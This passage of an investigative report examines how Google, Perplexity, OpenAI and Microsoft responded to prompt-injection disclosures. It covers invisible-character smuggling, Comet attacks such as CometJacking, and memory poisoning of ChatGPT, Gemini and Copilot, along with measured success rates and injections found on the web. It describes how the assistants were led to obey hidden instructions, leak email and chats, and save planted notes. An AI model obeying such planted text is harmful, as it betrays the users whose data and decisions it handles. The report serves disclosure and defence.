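FireTail's report concerned Workspace, where Gemini mostly gives information, and Google may have judged the report on that product alone. But Rehberger complained that Google had not fixed the behaviour in the model or in the API, through which other developers use the model. Every product built on Gemini therefore has the same weakness unless its developers filter the characters themselves. Some developers might want the raw characters, for example to build a tool that detects smuggled text, but Google could remove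 them by default and let those developers ask for them.

### Whether Google has changed Gemini since

Google has not publicly reversed its reply to FireTail. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), Google's fullest later account of Workspace's defences, appeared in April and does not mention invisible characters. Adam Gavish, of Google's security team for generative AI, writes that Google reproduces and catalogues publicly disclosed attacks to make sure its products are not affected. He also describes a central system that can block a new attack by matching patterns in text, without retraining a model. That system would be well suited to blocking tag characters.

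Gavish adds that Gemini has become "significantly more adept" at ignoring injected instructions, but gives no figures. Google may therefore have weakened Markopoulos's attack, through a filter or training, without announcing it. Anyone with two Google accounts could repeat the calendar test in a few minutes, though the result would only show how Gemini behaved that day.

Fraudsters have meanwhile combined the two hiding methods. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the email security company Sublime Security observed invoice fraud emails containing instructions for AI assistants that might read them on an employee's behalf. The instructions were written in tag characters inside an element formatted to be invisible. The visible text was an ordinary attempt to deceive the employee.

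## Perplexity Comet: a rejected report followed by a fix

Google rejected FireTail's report and has not publicly reversed that decision. Perplexity's response is harder to interpret. In the autumn of 2025, the AI search company dismissed two reports about its new browser, Comet, but also changed the browser to block both attacks.

The AI assistant in Comet's side panel can read the page on the screen, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. If the user is logged in to Gmail, the assistant can also open Gmail. Perplexity launched Comet on 9 July 2025 for subscribers paying $200 a month and made it free on 2 October, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

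### What Perplexity already knew

Perplexity had good reason to believe that planted text could make Comet leak email, because tests it commissioned had shown this. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), Perplexity hired the security firm to test the browser before launch. In April 2025 the testers built several attacks that sent a user's Gmail messages to an outside server after the user asked for a summary of a web page. One attack worked only because the testers had made spelling mistakes in the planted text. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent. A vendor that retypes a researcher's attack slightly differently may therefore see it fail and conclude in good faith that it doesn't work.

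Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. Sixteen days after the launch, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported an attack with the same outline. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a user who opens a Reddit discussion and clicks Comet's summary button. One comment contains hidden instructions. The assistant looks up the user's email address, requests a login code for their Perplexity account, reads the code in Gmail and posts both in a reply on Reddit. The attacker, who only had to post the comment, can then take over the account.

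Perplexity did not dispute that the attack Brave reported was realistic. It acknowledged the report within two days and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete a day later. Brave's test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was fixed, and Brave published the details on 20 August. Perplexity's head of communications said, "This vulnerability is fixed." Brave then tested again, found that Perplexity had not fully stopped "the kind of attack described", and reported it a second time. The two companies may have meant different things, since Perplexity could have blocked the published attack but not close variants of it.

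In October, Brave published another prompt injection attack on Comet. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes hiding instructions in an image as faint text. Comet's assistant followed them when the user took a screenshot and asked about it. Brave had given Perplexity 20 days' notice before publishing. Willison (2025) could not tell from Brave's post whether Perplexity had fixed the problem.

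Brave had a commercial interest in these findings because it was building its own assistant, Leo, to browse on the user's behalf. Willison pointed out that Leo would face the same problem. Perplexity made a similar point in a post on 22 October, calling malicious prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry". According to The Decoder (2025), Perplexity later worked on a defence called BrowseSafe and described the access that browser agents have as an "unexplored attack surface". Trail of Bits had already examined some of it for Perplexity in April.

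### CometJacking

On 27 August, a week after Brave's publication, LayerX reported an attack it named CometJacking. As in Varonis's attacks on Copilot, clicking a link gave the assistant instructions the attacker had put in the address. These instructions made the assistant consult the user's connected accounts and its memory of the user, apply a simple encoding to what it found, and send the result to LayerX's server. The encoding was enough to get past Perplexity's check for sensitive data leaving the browser. In LayerX's tests, one link took messages from a connected email account and another took calendar invitations.

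The victim had to click a link and must already have connected a mailbox or calendar. Both conditions are plausible, since Perplexity promoted Comet as an assistant that could handle email and calendars. CyberInsider attributed the phrase "zero-click" to LayerX, but LayerX's head of security research, Michelle Levy, told The Hacker News (*CometJacking*, 2025) that the attack worked "in one click". LayerX wrote that a page could silently redirect the browser to the link, but it did not describe testing this.

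LayerX was less clear about how much an attacker could take. It describes the exposed data in one place as whatever had passed through the assistant, such as an email the user had asked Comet to rewrite, but elsewhere says that the test link copied all the messages in the account. The difference would matter to anyone grading the report.

Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". That is hard to defend, because even a few drafts are private data and an outsider would have received them. Microsoft accepted a report of a similar attack, Reprompt, which Varonis submitted in the same month.

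Perplexity gave a different account after LayerX published. In *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity’s Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*, Perrigo (2025) reports that a Perplexity spokesperson said on 7 October that LayerX had worded its report poorly and had not answered requests for clarification. The spokesperson said Perplexity had "later identified the issue independently and patched it" and that nobody had exploited the flaw, and promised to prevent such "miscommunication" in future.

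Perplexity found the same issue itself and patched it, so it no longer believes that the issue has no impact. This settles the question of realism in LayerX's favour. The two companies still disagree about who failed to communicate. LayerX's account mentions the rejection but no requests for clarification. Their messages would show whether and when Perplexity asked for clarification, but neither company appears to have published them.

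Perplexity's explanation is plausible, since LayerX's public write-up is also ambiguous about the data. But Perplexity reversed at least one other rejection from those weeks after the finding was published. On 16 September the AI security firm ActiveFence reported that text hidden in a web page or a Google document could make Comet's assistant show a false upgrade notice with a link to a fake payment page. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) records that Perplexity marked the report "non-applicable" on 25 September. ActiveFence published on 6 October, and three days later Perplexity reclassified the finding and raised its severity. ActiveFence then took its post down for four days to give Perplexity time to fix the problem.

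ActiveFence's attack only deceives the user, who still has to follow the link and type in card details. Google had refused a Gemini report for that reason, so Perplexity had a better excuse for rejecting ActiveFence's report than LayerX's, but it still reversed its decision. A poorly worded report may explain one mistaken rejection, but a second makes it more likely that Perplexity's triage was part of the problem.

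### SquareX and the hidden interface

The next dispute involved the same argument over realism, and both sides answered in more detail. It did not involve prompt injection, because no language model had to read planted text and obey it.

Browsers normally stop web pages and extensions from starting programs on the computer. On 19 November 2025 SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* described an interface in Comet that let one of the browser's two built-in extensions do this. One extension handled analytics and the other carried out the assistant's actions. Neither appeared in the list of extensions, and users could not turn them off. Both communicated only with pages on Perplexity's own site, so an attacker first had to get control of one of those pages or of an extension.

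SquareX did this by loading a malicious extension that impersonated the analytics extension. The fake extension inserted a script into a Perplexity page, and the script passed a command to the other built-in extension. That extension then used the interface to launch the WannaCry ransomware.

Perplexity told SecurityWeek that the scenario was "contrived" and called the work "fake security research" (*SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*). Its spokesperson Jesse Dwyer wrote to TechRadar that a person would have to turn on developer mode, a setting for people who write extensions, and load the malware by hand (*Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*).

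SquareX agreed that its researchers had done that. Nishant Sharma, its head of security research, said in Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* that this method showed what the interface permitted without compromising Perplexity itself. He said a real attacker would more likely use cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an outsider run a script in someone else's web page, or tamper with the network connection. Both require much less from the victim.

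SquareX had demonstrated that a script on a Perplexity page could run a program on the computer. Perplexity was right, though, that SquareX had not shown a realistic way to get the script there. An attacker who can persuade someone to switch on developer mode and install a malicious extension could probably persuade them to run the ransomware directly. SquareX did not show a scripting flaw in Perplexity's site, and encryption makes it difficult to insert the script by tampering with a connection.

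Scripting flaws are common, and in an ordinary browser one usually exposes only the victim's account on a single site. If SquareX was right, such a flaw on Perplexity's site would have exposed a Comet user's whole computer. SquareX also warned that an attacker could phish a Perplexity employee. Perplexity answered that this mattered only if the employee had access to Comet's production systems, and that every technology company runs that risk. That is a fair reply about employees, since anyone who controls a browser's updates can run code on its users' machines. But it doesn't cover scripting flaws, which an attacker can exploit without controlling the updates.

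An expert quoted in SecurityBuzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security* said Comet shouldn't allow even the step that Perplexity called contrived. The expert said nobody should be able to replace Comet's core components through the extensions page, "even in developer mode".

### Consent prompts and an unreadable report

Perplexity called it "categorically false" that Comet ran local commands without consent. It said users set up local tools themselves, specify the exact command, and must confirm any further command. Sharma replied that his team had installed no local tool and seen no confirmation prompt. He said the attack had worked on every copy of Comet for Windows and macOS "without any additional configuration". That overstates the case, because the demonstration needed developer mode.

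Both accounts of the prompts could be true. Comet may have asked for consent on the screens for setting up a tool, while the interface underneath accepted commands without checking that anyone had used those screens. SquareX's script would then have skipped the prompts. This is a guess, but outsiders could test it more easily than the claims in the Grafana dispute. The disputed behaviour came from ordinary code on users' computers, so a copy of the browser from before the change should still contain it. SquareX said three outside researchers had repeated the attack. A recording by one of them that starts with a fresh installation would show whether a prompt appeared.

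The companies also disagree about the bug report. SquareX said it notified Perplexity on 4 November and heard nothing. Dwyer said SquareX had sent only a link to a Google document that Perplexity could not open, and never answered a request for access. SiliconANGLE's *SquareX warns hidden API in Perplexity’s Comet browser enables full device takeover* (2025) reported that Perplexity had declined to comment before publication, which is consistent with either account. A dated copy of Perplexity's request would settle this. It was the second time in about six weeks that Perplexity had said a researcher ignored its questions. Even if Perplexity's account is correct, it explains only why the company did nothing before 19 November.

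Soon after SquareX published, the attack stopped working. Hackread's *Hidden 'AI Key' in Perplexity's Comet Browser Allows Full Device Control* reports that it had still worked the day before, but that Comet now returned an error saying that local MCP was not enabled. Perplexity had not announced the change, but a spokesperson confirmed it when Help Net Security asked, and attributed it to an "abundance of caution".

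### Whether a patch concedes the point

Perplexity said it made the change because publicity would lead many people to try attacks of their own. If even one new attack succeeded, the spokesperson said, "we've still failed our users". Perplexity thereby conceded that someone might find a workable route to the interface, which was close to SquareX's main argument, but not that SquareX's demonstration was realistic. Switching the interface off probably also caused little disruption, since Sharma expected the assistant's other functions to keep working. A company might do that for a risk it considered very small. Similarly, Grafana Labs' quick repair of its image check did not show that the rest of Noma's attack worked.

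Perplexity responded quite differently to a report it accepted. In October 2025 Zenity Labs reported that a calendar invitation could make Comet open files on the user's computer and send their contents to an attacker when the user asked the assistant to accept the meeting. According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, Perplexity reproduced the attack, rated it critical and changed the code so that the assistant could not open local files, regardless of the model's output. Zenity tested the fix at Perplexity's request and found a way around it. Perplexity then issued a second patch, which Zenity confirmed on 13 February 2026, nearly four months after its report.

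| Report, 2025 | What the victim did | Perplexity's first response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave, July | Asked for a summary | Acknowledged the flaw | Made fixes that Brave found incomplete |
| LayerX, August | Clicked a link | "Not Applicable" | Said it had found and patched the issue itself |
| ActiveFence, September | Asked about a page, then had to follow a false link | "Non-applicable" | Raised the severity after publication |
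| Zenity Labs, October | Asked the assistant to accept a meeting | Acknowledged the flaw after six weeks | Blocked access to local files and had Zenity test the fix |
| SquareX, November | Loaded a malicious extension by hand | None, according to SquareX | Switched the interface off after publication |

Perplexity's conduct in these cases is more informative than its statements, because a vendor has reasons not to admit a flaw. In a legal letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) objected to Comet's activity in its online store and cited The Hacker News' article on CometJacking. Amazon wrote that Comet "is vulnerable" to prompt injection, more than three weeks after Perplexity said it had patched the flaw. Perplexity's much harsher reply to SquareX came about three weeks after the letter, though nothing shows that the letter influenced it.

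The most useful evidence about CometJacking would be Perplexity's internal record of the issue it says it found independently. A record from before LayerX's publication that rated the issue as serious would support Perplexity's account, but it would also show that the original rejection was wrong. If the record dates from when reporters were asking about the issue, the claim of independent discovery would be hard to believe. The patch would show whether Perplexity stopped links from giving the assistant instructions or only blocked the encoding LayerX used.

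To judge SquareX's attack, readers would need to know whether Perplexity's engineers reproduced it before they switched the interface off and, if so, whether they saw a consent prompt. If Perplexity later restored the interface with a new check on who can send commands, that would suggest its engineers had found a real gap. If it restored the interface unchanged once the publicity had passed, its claim that it acted out of caution would be more credible, although SquareX's warning about scripting flaws would apply again.

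## Attacks that persist in an assistant's memory

Perplexity, like most of the vendors before it, could point out that the victim had to do something, such as click a link. Researchers mainly answer that one action may be enough for a long series of attacks if the injection gets into the notes that many assistants now keep about their users.

### How an assistant remembers

A language model retains nothing between conversations, so the application around it simulates memory by saving short notes, such as the user's age or preferences, and adding them to the model's input later. In ChatGPT, the model saves a note by calling a tool, and the application lists the saved notes at the end of the system prompt in every new chat, according to Rehberger's 2024 post *ChatGPT* on Embrace The Red. An attacker who gets text saved as a note has therefore probably put it where the model gives it more weight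 than text from a web page.

Products differ in how they write and read these notes. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, where the model itself decides what to save, and others where a separate program picks out what to keep from the conversation. ChatGPT puts every note into the model's input. Other systems search for notes that resemble the user's question, or have a second model choose them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adds two less obvious ways for text to reach memory. Some agents store summaries of conversations that have grown too long, and some turn a finished task into a reusable procedure.

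Dash and colleagues say that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored note came from. A sentence saved from a stranger's web page looks the same as one the user typed.

### ChatGPT: a safety issue, then a vulnerability

In May 2024, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that outside content could write to ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default. This worked with a linked Google document and an uploaded image. ChatGPT at first refused to save anything from a web page, and Rehberger got around this only some of the time. He could also plant dozens of false notes at once, or delete all the real ones.

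OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger replied that the attack damaged the integrity of the user's stored data and affected all future conversations. OpenAI's label makes some sense for a false note, which resembles the kind of wrong answer that companies usually correct by training the model. It makes much less sense for the deletions, because few vendors would hesitate to call it a vulnerability if a stranger could erase a user's saved data through an ordinary web flaw.

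In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI a stronger demonstration that combined memory with an older weakness. He had reported in April 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data through the address of an image. OpenAI began checking such addresses that December, but only in the web version, and its newer macOS and Android apps shipped without effective protection. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the attack on the macOS app. When the user asked ChatGPT to look at an untrusted document or website, text planted there made ChatGPT save a note in its memory, telling it to send the conversation to the attacker through an invisible image. The attacker's server then received whatever the user typed and ChatGPT answered, including in new chats.

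OpenAI fixed this in September 2024 by closing the image route in the macOS app. The fix did not stop outside content from writing to memory, and Rehberger said explicitly that a website or document could still store whatever its author wanted.

OpenAI's two decisions are consistent if it counted only data theft as a security problem. But the saved note extended the leak from one conversation to all of them, and OpenAI left that part in place. Anyone who later found another way to send data out of ChatGPT could have combined it with memory again. Rehberger pointed out that the repaired image check still let some information through.

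### Gemini: low likelihood, low impact

Google started from a stronger position than OpenAI because Gemini generally doesn't use sensitive tools, including the one that saves notes, while it is processing outside content. Rehberger got around this by delaying the request, in an attack he reported to Google in December 2024 and published the following February. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a user who uploads a document and asks for a summary. Text planted in the document makes Gemini add a condition to its summary that a common reply such as "yes" will save certain notes, and then ask a question that invites that reply. When the user replies, Gemini treats the answer as the user's request to save the notes. In the demonstration, Gemini stored a false nickname and an age of 102, and repeated the age when asked.

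Google rated this an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact, though it did not rule out a fix by the product team. Rehberger's post doesn't give Google's reasoning, but several facts support a low likelihood. The victim had to obtain the attacker's document, upload it and continue the same conversation. Anyone who read the summary closely could see the condition, and Gemini displayed a notice, with a link to the saved notes, when it stored something. At the time, only paying subscribers had the feature. Rehberger himself called the method "a bit of a social engineering/phishing attack".

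He nevertheless thought it would be easy to get a user to continue the conversation, and expected the attack to become more likely as models handled longer texts, because an odd sentence is harder to spot in a long answer. Dash and colleagues later tested the same kind of delayed trick on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. The trick got OpenClaw to write the attacker's note to memory in 68% of cases, more than any other method they tried there, and HERMES in 76%. Both agents ran on a different model from Gemini, and the figures don't measure how many people would upload a stranger's file, but they suggest that delaying the attack is a fairly reliable technique.

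Google's low impact rating is harder to defend. Rehberger answered that the harm to an individual could be significant even if such attacks were rare, because false notes could influence that person's later decisions. The impact also depends on which note the attacker chooses. A reviewer who sees Gemini store an absurd age may reasonably consider it minor, but in the ChatGPT demonstration a note saved in much the same way leaked every conversation. To justify the rating, Google would have needed to show that no note could make Gemini do something harmful. In August 2025, Nassi and colleagues listed permanent memory poisoning as one of five classes of threat to Gemini's users and wrote that the risk from such attacks is "frequently perceived as low".

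### Copilot: closing the same door twice

Microsoft accepted reports that resembled the ones OpenAI and Google had played down. In autumn 2025, Rehberger found that a document could write to the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which was on by default for business customers. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes an attack that began, like the one on Gemini, with a summary and a one-word reply. Because of the stored note, if the user later pasted a password or code into Copilot, it displayed a small web page that loaded a font from the attacker's server, with the secret in the font's address.

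Microsoft told Rehberger that it had fixed the memory part on 6 December 2025, paid him a bounty that month, and closed the font route on 5 March 2026. The flaw, CVE-2026-24299, was rated Critical despite its low CVSS score. Microsoft's publication policy is one possible reason for the mismatch, and persistence is another, because the CVSS base score doesn't measure how long an attack lasts.

Rehberger had also shown that an uploaded file could write to the memory of the consumer version, Copilot Personal, and Microsoft reported fixing that on 6 December too. That month, Varonis told Microsoft that a web page could also write to Copilot Personal's memory.

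Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in Copilot Personal. One let a link run the attacker's prompt as soon as the victim clicked it, another let the prompt send data out through Copilot's ability to fetch web pages, and the last let an attacker add notes to Copilot's memory. Varonis calls CoSnitch a one-click attack, but its memory demonstration began with the user asking Copilot to summarise a page. The summary looked normal, and the user did not see that hidden text in the page had added a note to Copilot's memory. Varonis lists writing to memory among the things a malicious link could do, but says its research on the link focused on stealing data.

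Attention focused on the claim that the planted note survives password changes, session revocation and re-enrolling the device. This is credible and unsurprising, because those measures shut out an intruder who has stolen someone's login, whereas this attacker never logs in and the note is saved in the account. A company that follows its usual steps after a break-in could therefore leave the note in place, which is a practical reason to add a check of the assistant's memory to those steps. Varonis also wrote that the injection persists "forever", but acknowledged that the user can delete it in the memory settings.

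Microsoft accepted the report and shipped patches on 18 August 2026, eight months after Varonis's disclosure. The flaw is CVE-2026-24301 and has a severity score of 8.8, according to TechRadar. Varonis found no sign that anyone had exploited it, and Microsoft's advisory says customers need to do nothing. That is true of the flaw itself, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers, but a user whose assistant had already stored a planted note would still need to act unless Microsoft also found and removed such notes. Varonis doesn't mention any such clean-up.

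### How often it works

Rehberger and Varonis showed that these attacks could succeed, but not how often they did. Three research teams measured the success rate in 2026, each tracking planted text from when the assistant read it to a later conversation.

Pulipaka and colleagues combined harmless documents with false notes about the user to make 700 test cases, and ran them on six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had one language model write attack text and another criticise it until they found wording that worked across many documents. When the models controlled their own memory and the note concerned a preference or belief, this text got the note saved in 99.8% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 64.2% on Claude. A cruder attack that put the note in a fake customer review succeeded in only 4.2% of cases on GPT-5.5 and never on Claude. An attacker therefore needs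 either some skill in writing the text or a copy of someone else's wording.

For the attack to work, the assistant must save the note, retrieve it later, and act on it. When a later question was related to the note, a memory manager retrieved it for GPT-5.5 in 92% of tests, and the model then acted on it in 54%. Multiplying the success rates of the three stages gives the whole attack about a 50% chance of working. When the question was unrelated, the manager retrieved the note in 6% of tests and GPT-5.5 never acted on it. Across models, attacks using notes about preferences and beliefs succeeded in 41% to 74% of tests with related questions and in at most 1% with unrelated ones. For notes meant to make an agent take an action, success ranged from 3% to 66% with related questions.

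The researchers then took 25 attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites. On each site, 24 of the 25 planted the note. This result answers the objection that memory attacks work only on a researcher's replica, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in general, because the researchers chose ones that had already worked.

Dash and colleagues, from Huawei Canada and the University of Waterloo, ran 3,240 cases on OpenClaw and HERMES. Attackers got a note into memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES, and saved notes influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the success rates of the stages for each type of attack, then averaging the results, gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes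 from their design. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent decides to search. The study used a single model, and in the email, chat and web cases the researchers gave the agent the planted text in a labelled block instead of having the agent fetch it.

The longest test was by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a team from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft. They planted text once and then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks, in sequences of up to 60 sessions. For the most realistic version, they first filled the agent's memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. They ran 31 such sequences with four different attacker goals on each of five open-source memory systems:

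| Memory system | Agent obeyed in the session where it read the text | Agent obeyed in at least one later session | Share of all later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.1% of runs | 31.5% of runs | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 3.2% | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 10.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 12.9% | 21.8% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.2% | 45.2% | 5.3% |

On four of the five systems, the attack was more likely to work at some later point than immediately, even though it affected few individual tasks. A vendor that tests an injection in a single session and sees it fail would therefore underestimate the danger.

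The results also suggest that the attack does not last "forever". A full memory weakened it on every system, because old notes competed with the planted one, and stopped it entirely on Letta. Without the earlier conversations, the attack had lasted longest on Letta, where planted notes still influenced about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. By then, the effect on the other four systems had faded.

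Some widely reported work contains no measurements. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered a threat model from the security firm Forcepoint. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, the Forcepoint post by Faizan, describes an invented case in which a web page teaches an assistant to recommend a fake travel agency, and includes a short simulation. The simulated agent picks out its memories by matching fixed phrases and does not use a language model, so the simulation illustrates the idea but is not evidence of how often a real assistant would be fooled.

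### What persistence does to the odds

Persistence answers only part of a vendor's case, because it increases the harm from a successful injection but not the chance of success. In an invented example, one planted document in 200 gets a note saved. The victim has 300 conversations over the next year, one in 20 touches the subject of the note, and the assistant acts on the note in half of those. A saved note then spoils 7.5 conversations on average, and the chance that it spoils at least one is above 99.9%, although the measurements suggest that the effect would fade during the year. The chance that the document harms the victim at all is still about one in 200, the same as for an ordinary injection with those odds.

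Persistence greatly increases the harm from a successful attack without making the first success more likely. It is therefore a strong objection to the "low impact" part of Google's rating of the Gemini report, but a weak one to the "low likelihood" part. It also weakens the argument that the attack required the user to do something. The need for a single click or reply is a fair point if the loss is one email, but a poor excuse if the loss continues for months while the user does nothing unusual.

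Persistence improves the attacker's odds in one respect, because the flaws in a chain no longer have to exist at the same time. Late in 2025, Rehberger found that Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser could leak data by opening an attacker's web address. He wasn't sure whether the flaw that let him plant notes in its memory still existed when that feature appeared, but a note planted earlier might still have been there to exploit it. For the same reason, it matters that OpenAI's 2024 fix closed only the route for leaking data.

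A victim may never connect the harm with its cause. In Faizan's scenario, the assistant reads the page about travel disruption a month before the user's flight is cancelled. When it recommends the fake agency, the user has no reason to think of the page, and the false advice looks like something the assistant has learned about the user's company. An attacker can benefit from this without extracting any data, and Microsoft has observed companies trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories.

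Planting a note in an assistant's memory has one disadvantage for the attacker, because the note usually sits in a list that the victim can open and read. An ordinary injection may leave no trace once the chat is over.

### Notices, settings and logs

Vendors rely largely on that list in their defence. ChatGPT displays "Memory updated" when it saves something, and users can click the notice to see what changed. They can also delete single notes, turn memory off, or start a temporary chat that doesn't use it. Copilot shows a similar notice in small type, and Gemini has a page of saved information. Rehberger recommends checking all of these, so the disagreement is over whether they are enough.

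A notice helps only if the user reads it and finds it suspicious. Assistants often save harmless notes, so the notice looks routine, and it may appear while the user is reading a summary. Varonis says most people never open their memory settings, and TechRadar says much the same, though neither gives figures. The users in these disputes also had not chosen to take a risk, because ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot had memory on by default. LayerX's victim, by contrast, had installed a tool and changed its permissions.

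Microsoft (2026) largely conceded the researchers' argument in a post on 22 June. It wrote that memory lets an attacker prepare an attack over time, that "defenses are often lower and forensics are harder" when the harm comes later, and that human approval is harder to arrange because saving often happens separately from the conversation. Microsoft credited Rehberger with finding the problem first. It said that Microsoft 365 Copilot now filters suspected injections out of notes before saving them and checks each explicit request to save against what the user asked for.

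Such filters and instructions have had mixed results in published tests, none of which covered Microsoft's own. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models carefully tuned instructions not to save notes from outside content. Claude and Gemini then saved almost nothing. The rate for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 fell to 6%, but rose again to 65% when the researchers adapted the attack. Dash and colleagues found that the best of four injection detectors caught 68% of their attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught only 42.5% of attacks whose planted text read like ordinary information and contained no command.

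Microsoft also responded to a complaint about missing audit logs. According to Microsoft's documentation as of 13 April 2026, which Rehberger quoted in his write-up of the Copilot attacks, memory actions produced no audit log entries. He called "on by default, no audit logs" indefensible. By the June post, Microsoft was recording memory updates in logs that a customer's security team can search. These logs help companies investigate but do little for people using personal accounts at home, who still have only the notice and the list.

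Rehberger proposes that the assistant ask for approval before saving a note, unless the user has clearly requested it. That would stop notes from being saved without the user's knowledge, but users approve many such requests by habit, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. Faizan proposes storing the source of each note and whether the user confirmed it, and holding back any note that contradicts an existing one. Microsoft also names a clear record of origin as a design principle, but describes its principles as the direction it is heading in. If the list of saved notes showed their sources, a user could see, for example, that a note about a travel agency came from a web page they had asked about in July.

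Even then, deleting the note might not be enough. Yang and colleagues found that an agent that acts on a planted note may save a new one about what it did. With their simplest attack text, between 18% and 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted material included such a copy, depending on the memory system. With text tuned to each system, the range was 37% to 63%. A user who removes the original could leave the copies behind, and these might be recorded as coming from the user's own earlier conversation with the assistant.

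## Injection attacks seen outside research demonstrations

Microsoft, Grafana Labs and Perplexity said they knew of no real attack using the flaws researchers had reported to them. How much this proves depends on whether the companies would have noticed an attack. People did notice some prompt injection attacks in 2026, including attempts to plant notes in assistants' memories.

### Buttons that write to memory

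Some websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already written. Microsoft reported in 2026 that some companies add a second request, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Both requests are in the link's address, as in the one-click attacks on Copilot and Comet, so visitors don't see the second one before clicking unless they inspect the link.

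Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found at least 50 distinct prompts written to influence an AI assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free link-generating tools, whose makers market them as a "growth hack" for getting AI assistants to cite a site.

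Microsoft counted fifty differently worded prompts, which could have reached a few hundred people or several million. It did not publish how many emails contained the links, how many people clicked them, or how often an assistant saved the note and later changed a recommendation because of it. Microsoft could probably have estimated the clicks, since the same post gives customers a search that lists which of their users followed such links.

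Microsoft said that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour. It described the prompts both as running automatically after the click and as filling in the assistant's input field. If an assistant only fills in the field, the user still has to send the request and can read it first. But the request arrives as the user's own message, so the assistant has less reason to distrust it than text on a web page. The count is therefore good evidence that ordinary businesses attempt persistent injection, but it does not measure how many people received biased advice.

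### Hidden instructions on public web pages

Anyone can search the public web for planted instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about one in 124,000. Adding data from two services that scan internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

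Website operators had planted 80.6% of the injections in the archive themselves. Another 17.6% were in material from outside contributors, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. Brave's Reddit attack on Comet belongs to this last group, in which the researchers found 220 injections on 127 pages. The true number is probably higher because the archive leaves out most social media.

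Nearly half of the injections were defensive. About 4,000 were instructions to AI systems not to use the site's content, and about 3,000 were meant to make automated visitors reveal themselves. About 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation. Khodayari and colleagues also tested how well such text works by having 13 models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. Smaller models obeyed the injections in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the models obeyed in 0.2% to 1.1% of trials.

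Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages, and published its results in April 2026. It matched known phrases, had Gemini classify the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had reported in March on pages found through its own monitoring. Neither company published a total, but Unit 42 gave percentages:

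| Purpose of the injection | Google's scan | Unit 42's monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Pranks and nonsense output | Many instances | 28.6% |
| Search manipulation | Found, some of it apparently automated | 8.1% |
| Keeping AI systems away | Many instances | 8.1% |
| Getting past AI content checks | Not a separate category | 9.5% |
| Unauthorised payments | Not a separate category | 6.2% |
| Theft of data | A small number, unsophisticated | Found, share not listed separately |
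| Destroying data | Several websites | 14.2% |

Google's example of attempted data theft was a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the exfiltration prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted that research at scale. But it found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no count, so the increase could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

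Unit 42 wrote that attackers were "actively" using injection as a weapon, a stronger conclusion than its cases support. It had little information on which injections succeeded, so it graded each case by what the attacker intended. A hidden line on a website telling an AI to delete its database received the top grade, Critical, although Unit 42 did not report that any AI had obeyed it. Its 12 published cases also include a page that tried to make an AI agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and one that asked for the same word five million times.

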